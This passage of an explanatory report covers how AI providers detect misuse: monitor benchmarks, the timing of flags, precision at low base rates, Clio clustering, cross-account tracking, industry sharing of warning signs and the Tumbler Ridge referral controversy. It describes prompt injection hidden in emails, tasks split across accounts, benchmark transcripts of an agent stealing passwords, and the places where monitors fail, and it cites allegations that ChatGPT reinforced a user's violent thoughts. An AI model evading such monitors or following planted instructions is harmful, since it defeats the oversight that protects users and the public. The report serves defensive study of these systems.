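|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful traces flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
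| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The monitors differ greatly on chunks (first row) but only slightly on traces (second row). A harmful trace contained about nine harmful chunks on average, so Kimi K3 could miss several and still flag the trace. The chunk results matter to a provider that wants to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. For a provider that only wants a list of accounts to investigate, the two monitors are nearly equal at this setting. Under a stricter limit, with only 1% of harmless traces flagged, the probe has a clearer lead, flagging 80.2% of harmful traces against Kimi K3's 64.9%.

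Kimi K3 did better in the last row, which covers 3,217 real coding sessions with no misuse. It flagged one session, while the probe flagged about 18. The methods differed, since the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 judged whole sessions, but a false flag that stops a programmer's work is just as disruptive under either method.

Part of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 probably comes from the labels. The probe learned from a million examples labelled by the same process as the test set, so it could pick up any quirks in how that process classified harm, while Kimi K3 had to apply the written policy from a single prompt. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may also be labelling errors. Alfano and colleagues manually checked chunks from harmful traces that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many seemed harmful to them.

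They also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded, and with it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged by the end of the answer. But the attacker had never faced the probe and so couldn't adapt to it. The company should probably expect a persistent attacker to succeed more often than 0.56% of the time.

The probe also did worse on real sessions than on invented ones. On real sessions, it flagged 92.5% of harmful traces and wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless ones. On invented sessions, where the harmful traces came from an automated attacker, the rates were 97.8% and 2.5%. Since invented conversations are much easier to obtain, many published figures may somewhat overstate how well monitors work on real ones.

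### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor may flag the right conversation too late to prevent harm. If an agent emails stolen data to a criminal and the monitor flags it a minute later, the provider can close the account but can't get the data back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from the University of Oxford, measures the timing of monitors' flags, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and 17 monitor configurations.

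The transcripts cover two problems. A user can spread a harmful task over several requests that each look harmless, or a third party can hide an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent does something its user never wanted. Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window, which begins when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the final goal. In one 72-message transcript, an agent helps a user steal passwords from a company's employees. The window opens at message 25, when the agent sets about sending the employees a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data away.

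The table shows four configurations on the first problem. All use the language model Gemma 4 and are allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Everything so far | The intent behind all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
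| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another step picks out | The quotations | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitors do well by the usual measure, but even the best one placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Almost all the other flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of the early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened.

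Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. If the flag only adds the conversation to a list for review, an early warning is welcome, because more evidence will arrive before anyone reads it. If the flag stops the agent, the provider has interrupted someone for looking up a company's website, which many job applicants do. Some of the early flags were only slightly early. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as well-timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five configurations checked.

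What the monitor judges matters even more for hidden instructions. Pramod and colleagues measured how often a monitor gives a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.52 for a monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks and 0.985 for one that read the same text but judged the agent's action. In this part of the test, the harmless transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor that gives high scores to sinister text will give them to both kinds of transcript.

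The same thing happens when a model refuses a user's request. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts that are identical until the agent would have started to do harm, when it refuses instead. With most of the models tested, even the monitors meant to judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The monitor gives a high score to a conversation full of alarming requests, although no harm will follow. With nearly every model, one configuration scored the refusals themselves between 8 and 9.3 out of 10.

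Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives. That is right for a monitor whose job is to block harmful actions, since a refusal leaves nothing to block. But a provider may also want to know who is asking. The request to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused, was one of the clearest signs of what that user was doing. Many people who receive a refusal, though, asked out of curiosity or did not know the rule. A sensible provider would record refused requests separately from cases where the model gave harmful help, and treat them as weaker evidence of misuse. To do that, it needs a monitor that scores the request and the reply separately, as Reflection AI's probe does.

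The Oxford test has some weaknesses. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and other language models decided where the harm began. When two of these models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time, so a monitor can miss the window because the window is misplaced. Pramod and colleagues also chose each monitor's best threshold on the same transcripts they used to grade it. Choosing the threshold on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's share of well-timed flags by an average of about 12 percentage points.

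### Why most flags are false

A limit of 5% or 10% on false positives is reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory. It would be hopeless for a large chatbot, because nearly all of the chatbot's conversations are harmless. What matters to a reviewer is precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse. It depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate of misuse b:

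precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

The following numbers are illustrative. A provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse, so the base rate is one in 100,000. The first row uses the 93.1% and 5% from Reflection AI's test as if they applied to whole conversations.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
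| Sensitive | 93.1% | 5% | 931 | about 5,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Strict, followed by a second stage | 72% | 0.001% | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

With the sensitive monitor, a reviewer would read about 5,400 flagged conversations for each real case. The strict monitor misses another 131 cases, but the reviewer would read only 126 conversations for each real one. Reducing false positives helps much more than increasing recall because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted false flags on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose their thresholds.

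The second stage in the last row examines only what the strict monitor has flagged, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It keeps 720 of the 800 true flags and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing all 1,720 takes about 287 hours, or seven weeks for one full-time employee. Reviewing everything the strict monitor flags would take about 16,800 hours, and reviewing everything the sensitive monitor flags would take over 800,000.

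This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. The harmless conversations that the first stage flags will mostly look like misuse, such as those of a security engineer testing her own company's defences. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless cybersecurity requests that resembled attacks. If the second stage had a false positive rate of 14% on the conversations it received, about 14,000 false flags would remain, precision would fall to about 5%, and the review would take roughly 2,450 hours.

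A provider can make the errors more independent by using a different type of monitor for each stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two text classifiers did, and that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. However, they measured agreement on attempts to get harmful answers, so it mostly shows that the two types miss different attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether they wrongly flag the same legitimate users, such as security engineers.

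The base rate is also a guess, since nobody outside the providers knows it and the providers may not know it either. With the same monitors, the two-stage system would have a precision of about 88% if misuse were ten times as common, and about 7% if it were a tenth as common. A provider therefore can't assume that a precision figure for fraud holds for biological weapons, where misuse is presumably far rarer.

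Low precision is easier to accept when a false flag does little harm. Anthropic's cascade refused 0.05% of queries, or 50 in every 100,000. If one query in 100,000 were misuse, at least 49 of those 50 refusals would be wrong. That may be tolerable for refusals, because a student who is wrongly refused an answer about toxins can rephrase the question or open a textbook, but the same flag would be a very poor reason to close her account.

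## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect misuse that is visible only in the number of conversations. Suppose a blogger who sells mattresses asks a chatbot for the search keywords that mattress buyers use, and it gives her a good list. This is a legitimate use. If the same request comes from 400 free accounts in one week, somebody is probably using them to produce spam. But each of those conversations looks just like the blogger's, so a monitor that flagged them would flag hers too.

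If one conversation in 50,000 is normally about mattress keywords, a provider with a million conversations a week should expect about 20 such conversations and would very rarely see more than 35 by chance. The 400 requests are therefore a reason to look at the accounts, but they don't prove misuse, because they could have an innocent cause, such as a marketing course that set the exercise as homework.

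### How Clio works

To count similar conversations, a provider first has to work out which ones are similar. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this. It has five steps:

1. **Extracting features.** Clio records several attributes of each conversation. A program counts the turns, and a language model writes a short description of the topic or task.
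2. **Grouping by meaning.** Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then assigns each embedding to the nearest of k group centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. **Labelling.** A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
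4. **Arranging the groups in a hierarchy.** There can be thousands of groups, so Clio places them under broader headings, such as "Writing assistance".
5. **Human inspection.** An analyst explores the groups on a map and can colour them by another feature, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Clio's main advantage over a monitor trained on known kinds of misuse is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but the test did not measure how much misuse an analyst would then find.

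### What Clio found

In one large group of requests, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were coordinated, and removed them. "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine," McCain told Platformer in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. The abuse was doing it for free across a large number of accounts.

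In a second case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules on its own, but Anthropic does not usually remove an account for a single violation of this sort. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also showed heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

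Anthropic also ran Clio when it was unsure what to expect, including before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

A provider can also use the groups to check its other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They then looked at groups where the two measures did not match.

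| Group of conversations | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged harmless ones, perhaps because of the personal details in them |
| Programming questions related to security | Flagged several harmless groups |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged harmless ones |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed violations |
| Requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
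| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | Flagged 31% |

These discoveries are useful because developers probably wouldn't have thought to test a misuse monitor on conversations about wizards. But a correlation between group averages can hide disagreement within a group. If the classifiers flag ten conversations out of 100 and Sonnet rates a different ten as harmful, the averages match even though the two never agree that a particular conversation is harmful. Tamkin and colleagues also treated Sonnet's ratings as correct, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be Sonnet's. A conversation the classifiers missed did not necessarily do harm, because Claude may have refused the request.

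Clio cannot establish what a user intended. It also misses rare single cases, because one request for help with a weapon does not form a group, so an analyst who finds nothing suspicious can't conclude that there was no misuse. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat Clio's results as leads, and at the time of the paper Anthropic did not close accounts automatically on the basis of a group.

### Research use and safety use

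The paper's title calls Clio "privacy-preserving", which fairly describes how Anthropic uses it for research. The models that write the descriptions and labels have instructions to leave out private information. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model reads the labels and removes groups that still reveal something private.

For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff have access. These changes are reasonable because a ring of five accounts might fall below the research version's minimum group size, and an investigator can't close accounts without identifying them. But the privacy tests in the paper are not evidence about the safety version, where users depend on Anthropic's control of its own staff. A student whose marketing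 homework is grouped with spammers' conversations may also come under review because of what other people wrote.

Even the research version is not watertight, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports extracting private information from summaries of this kind. *Urania* (2025) offers a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

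P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, given D′)

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect what an analyst sees. If ε is 0.1, including a particular conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has used Urania to study what people request from its image model, Nano Banana.

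The same guarantee makes Urania unsuitable for tracing accounts, because a result that barely depends on any one conversation can't be used to identify the person who wrote it. A provider could still use Urania to notice a new kind of misuse and then build a monitor for it.

### Following one user over time

Anthropic has extended Clio. It used Clio in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), and for investigations it added a method that examines one user in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic needed this method when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by generating false clicks.

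The method first uses a language model to summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens, including what the user wanted and what happened. The model then summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, in a report that grades the possible harm and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because a model that has wrongly classified a user as running a click farm will probably cite the interactions that look most like click-farm activity.

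Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. At that rate, a report on 300 interactions would include about 12 summaries that were not accurate enough. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic's investigators were using this method, Clio and classifiers together by March 2025.

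A harmful project can also consist of several pieces that are harmless separately. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a list of the pieces each account has obtained. Experts first specify what each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the answers in each conversation and marks which pieces they supplied. The system adds these pieces to the account's list and flags the account once the list contains a large enough share of what an attack requires.

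Isak and Dressman tested Magnet and two other monitors, all using the same language model, on 336 cases. Their percentages are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, and the counts below assume that split.

| Monitor | Attacks flagged, out of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
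| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Looking across conversations clearly helps, but Magnet found only five more attacks than the second monitor. The test covered two kinds of attack, and Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already described. It also ignores the user's stated purpose, because anyone can invent a good one. It may therefore flag someone preparing a fraud-awareness course who collects the same pieces as a fraudster.

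Magnet flagged six of 168 harmless cases, or about 3.6%. If 100 of a service's million users were carrying out such attacks, Magnet would flag 75 of them and about 36,000 other people. The true number of other people flagged might be lower, because the harmless cases seem to have included failed attacks, which are presumably easier to mistake for real ones than ordinary requests are.

### Comparing accounts in real time

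Clio works on a sample of past conversations, so it is better suited to finding a spam network than to stopping an attack in progress. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares accounts while they are active. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each new request is, and the system assigns the request to a group of similar ones. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group contains enough suspicious requests from other accounts, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

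The system compares each new request with the centre of each group of earlier requests. If 100,000 earlier requests are in 500 groups, it makes 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. About 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, a new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. At 100 to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

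Brown and colleagues found that this improvement shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and misuse on a large chatbot is presumably far rarer than one conversation in 100. For a general chatbot, 1.5% is also far too many harmless conversations to refuse. The monitor unexpectedly caught some attacks that did not involve dividing up a task, because testers who spent two months trying to defeat it tended to reuse similar attempts in different accounts.

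### Linking accounts and checking outside evidence

Similar conversations do not prove that one person controls the accounts, so investigators compare other records too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used them to copy Claude's abilities. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

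Investigators found that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. For MiniMax, they compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services. Anthropic now tries to attribute such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them individually.

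An investigator can combine several links between accounts by multiplying odds. Suppose the odds that two accounts have the same operator start at one to a million. If a shared payment card is 100,000 times as common among accounts with one operator as among other pairs, and a shared internet address is 1,000 times as common, the odds for a pair with both links become 100 to one in favour. The multiplication works only if the two links are independent. A married couple may share both a card and an address, so the second link adds much less evidence than it seems to.

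Anthropic found that services reselling access to Claude often used credentials stolen from legitimate companies. An account clearly linked to a campaign may therefore belong to one of its victims, so the provider should contact the owner before treating them as a culprit.

Investigators can also miss a link between accounts. OpenAI disclosed after the Tumbler Ridge killings that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account and that she had then opened a second one. According to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company discovered the second account only when the police announced her name.

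*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks, because they can monitor a user over time only if they can recognise that user. But an identity check attaches a legal name to private conversations, including ones about health. Anthropic's systems can require a check when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale, which seems better than requiring one from every user.

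Evidence from outside the service can fill gaps, but investigators have to check it. In June 2024, an error message posted on X appeared to show that the account posting it was a Russian "troll" that had run out of credit for an OpenAI model. The post spread quickly. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the message could not have come from its models. The account's owner had used those models for earlier posts, apparently to provoke arguments, but was probably in the United States. An investigator who trusted the post would have been right that the owner used ChatGPT, but probably wrong to blame Russia.

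### Sharing warning signs between companies

A person banned by one provider can move to another, so companies have reason to warn each other. The most developed example is in child protection, where 31 technology companies and financial institutions share signs of child sexual exploitation through a programme described in Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. In 2025 they shared 983,602 signs and reported acting against 31,504 accounts as a result. In one case, information from Meta led the payments company Block to 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without it.

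Most of the signs were web addresses or hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file so that another company can recognise a copy. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were information about accounts. A hash of an illegal image identifies the image rather than a person, and the image is also illegal on other companies' services. Much of the misuse of chatbots involves no equivalent file to match, and two companies can disagree about whether a user was researching a minister or stalking one.

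In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A paying customer who uses a model to track protesters doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Anthropic also joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

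Sources disagree about how far the cooperation goes. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect and block unauthorised copying. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says American companies are not collaborating to stop it. Perhaps the companies exchange some warning signs but withhold others. The think tank FDD (2026) says companies are cautious because sharing large amounts of user data or information they use to set prices could lead to prosecution under competition law.

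For users, the main danger is that one company's mistake spreads to others. Lantern's rules address this by requiring each company to review a shared signal and look for a violation on its own service before acting. The rule is sensible, but the signal may still influence how a company judges what it finds. Suppose one company shares a signal about a woman because a thief used her account. A second company finds a borderline conversation in her history and, with the warning in mind, bans her. A third sees that two companies have acted and treats their decisions as independent evidence, although both stem from the same theft.

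Correcting the mistake could also be difficult. If another company discovers the theft, it can send feedback, but only the company that uploaded the sign to Lantern can remove it. Participants removed 44,210 signs in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Many of these may not have been errors, because companies also have to delete signs when their retention period ends.

The harm to someone wrongly listed depends on who receives the warning. If a chatbot company bans her by mistake, she can use a competitor, unless the competitor has acted on the same warning. Losing a bank account could leave her unable to receive her wages or pay her rent. The Tech Coalition commissioned a separate human rights review of the financial institutions' part in Lantern, partly because people need financial services to exercise many other rights.

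## Reviewing flags, closing accounts and informing the police

A provider that has received a warning, whether from its own monitor or from another company, still has to decide what to do about the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes how the company does this when someone may be planning violence:

1. **Flag.** Automated tools, including classifiers, language models and blocklists, mark a conversation or account.
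2. **Review.** A trained employee reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.
3. **Dismissal or ban.** The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority or ask for a more detailed review. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account and any others that the same person holds.
4. **Investigation.** A limited number of cases with signs of serious harm outside the service go to investigators, who assess the risk with structured criteria.
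5. **Referral.** OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".
6. **Appeal.** The user can challenge an enforcement decision, and OpenAI reviews it.

The conversation usually gives a reviewer enough evidence to ban a user, because the reviewer only has to establish that she broke a rule. To refer her to the police, however, an investigator has to predict what she will do, and the best evidence for that may be in her house or her medical records, which the provider can't access.

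The steps also differ in how easily anyone can correct a mistake.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What can still be corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A score above a threshold, or a match with a list | Almost any false flag, because a reviewer can dismiss it |
| Review | The conversation and the account's history | A needless escalation, which the investigators can drop |
| Ban | A serious breach of the usage policy | A wrongful ban, if the user appeals |
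| Investigation | Signs of serious harm outside the service | The conclusion, though staff have already read the conversations |
| Referral | A credible and imminent risk to somebody | Very little, since the police already have the name |
| Appeal | The user's own explanation | The ban, but not the referral |

All of these corrections help users whom the provider has treated too harshly. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, or investigators wrongly decide against a referral, nobody appeals, because the people in danger don't know that anyone made a decision about them. A second reviewer could reread some dismissed cases, but more staff would then be reading the conversations of users, most of whom are innocent.

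Users also need specific notice to appeal effectively. A security engineer whose account OpenAI has closed for "cyber abuse" can explain her work if she knows which week's activity led to the closure, but she has to guess if she knows only that she broke the usage policy. Providers have a reason to be vague with a real attacker, who could learn from the details, but they can name the rule and the approximate date without explaining how their monitors work.

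### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees reviewed the conversations, and the company closed the account. It considered telling the police but did not, according to OpenAI statements reported by Fortune (2026).

On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later disclosed the second account, which it had failed to connect with the first.

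In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account it had banned in June. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in a provincial government statement in September that OpenAI's leaders had yet to match their commitments with meaningful action for the people most affected.

The first lawsuit came in March, when the parents of a girl whom the attacker had critically injured sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, according to Medicine Hat News' *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026). On 29 April, families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco. According to Brumfiel's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), these mainly claim that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the conversations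 and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it reinforced violent thoughts when it should have challenged them.

Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their new allegation that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September.

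Some of what people say about the case is agreed, and some of it is only a claim by one side.

| | Established | Alleged in the lawsuits | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The conversations** | They led to a flag, a staff review and a ban | They showed "gun violence activity and planning" and a credible threat to real people | It accepts that they were concerning enough for a ban |
| **The staff's advice** | The company considered telling the police | Investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | It disputes the plaintiffs' account of its internal decisions |
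| **Who decided** | OpenAI did not tell the police | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators, and Altman approved | Lehane had no part in the decision, and neither politics nor public relations influenced it |
| **ChatGPT's part** | The attacker used ChatGPT | The model encouraged her violent thoughts | It has a "zero tolerance" policy on assisting violence and has strengthened its safeguards |

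The allegation about the staff's advice has some support from outside the lawsuits. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that several reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities and that the leaders chose not to. The allegation about Lehane, who is not a defendant, is weaker. The complaint that Bond quotes makes it "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

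No court has tested any of this. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Sharma replied that the decision not to call the police was made in California.

### Detection worked

In June 2025 the monitor flagged one account out of an enormous number, and employees read the conversations and judged them serious enough to close it. A monitor with better recall would have produced the same flag. The dispute is about what the company did afterwards and about the second account, where the failure was in linking the accounts rather than in recognising a dangerous conversation.

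Whether the decision was wrong at the time depends on what the conversations contained, and OpenAI has not made them public. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia asked for them and the company refused. If the attacker had described a plan to shoot people at her school, the decision is very hard to defend under any standard. If she had written violent scenes with no target or date, the reviewers may have correctly applied a flawed standard, and Altman's apology is consistent with either case.

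The conversations look more like a plan now that we know what happened than they may have looked in June. But this is a weaker defence if the Journal's reporting is right, because several of the people who read them were alarmed before anything had happened.

British Columbia's filing states that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but the likelihood depends on what the police would have found, whether they had grounds to remove any weapons, and whether anyone would have kept in touch with her over the following eight months. OpenAI uses this uncertainty in its motion, pointing to local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. That is a fair point about who should pay damages, but a weaker argument against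 making the call, because a company doesn't need to be confident that the police will succeed before telling them something they would want to know.

The case also shows that a ban is a poor response to planned violence. A scammer who relies on ChatGPT to translate can't do so after a ban, so closing the account does some good even if the police never hear of him. Someone planning a shooting may have been using the chatbot mostly to talk, and losing it doesn't change the plan. The ban also stops the provider from seeing what that person writes next. So a reviewer who bans someone over a dangerous conversation without referring it to the police should at least have to write down why.

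Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, sees a conflict of interest. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". It isn't obvious, though, whether a company's financial interest favours reporting users or staying silent. Before the attack, a company that reported its users to the police risked bad publicity for spying on them, but now it risks lawsuits if it doesn't report them. Even before the September complaints, NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Someone reported needlessly may also sue, but would get much less sympathy in the press, so I expect the financial pressure to favour reporting.

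### What OpenAI changed

Before the attack, reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explained in October 2025. The April post describes flexible criteria, under which a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This is sensible, since few people type out a complete plan, but it leaves more to investigators' judgement. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria they use.

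The post appeared the day before the seven April lawsuits became public and did not mention Tumbler Ridge, which Harrison Dupré found bizarre.

OpenAI announced a second set of changes on 30 October, in a post listed on its *Safety* news page as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. These measures are useful because they give the company options between ignoring a user and banning her. They are also easy to reverse. A crime writer whose chat is cut off loses an afternoon's work, which is less serious than losing her account.

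ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give users it believes to be under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. Such rules avoid having to judge intentions, but they will frustrate some users with legitimate reasons to ask, such as a 17-year-old who hunts with her parents.

A provider can also inform someone other than the police. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. In April it promised a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A mother may know at once whether her son is writing a horror story or has stopped sleeping, and contacting her avoids sending armed police to him. But she may also be the person he is angry with or afraid of, so investigators would have to consider who receives the message.

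Alerts to parents also help only if they arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found that testers triggered no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts. The tests covered danger to the user, so they don't show how OpenAI handles threats to others. They are still a good reason not to rely on alerting parents instead of the police yet.

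### The cost of reporting too much

When the woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, Anthropic judged the threat credible and did inform the local police, according to the local television report that Wilkins cites. She is charged with making a written threat of violence. She had named a target and a weapon, so most investigators would probably have made the same decision, and after Tumbler Ridge it would be harder to decide against informing the police.

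Public information is not enough to tell whether the referral prevented a shooting or led to a felony charge against someone who was venting to a machine, because either would have ended with an arrest and no attack. She apparently did not realise that employees could read her messages, which makes them better evidence of what she was thinking but weaker evidence that she meant to threaten anyone.

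A case in Brazil shows that a referral to the police can have serious consequences before a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, recounts a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son.

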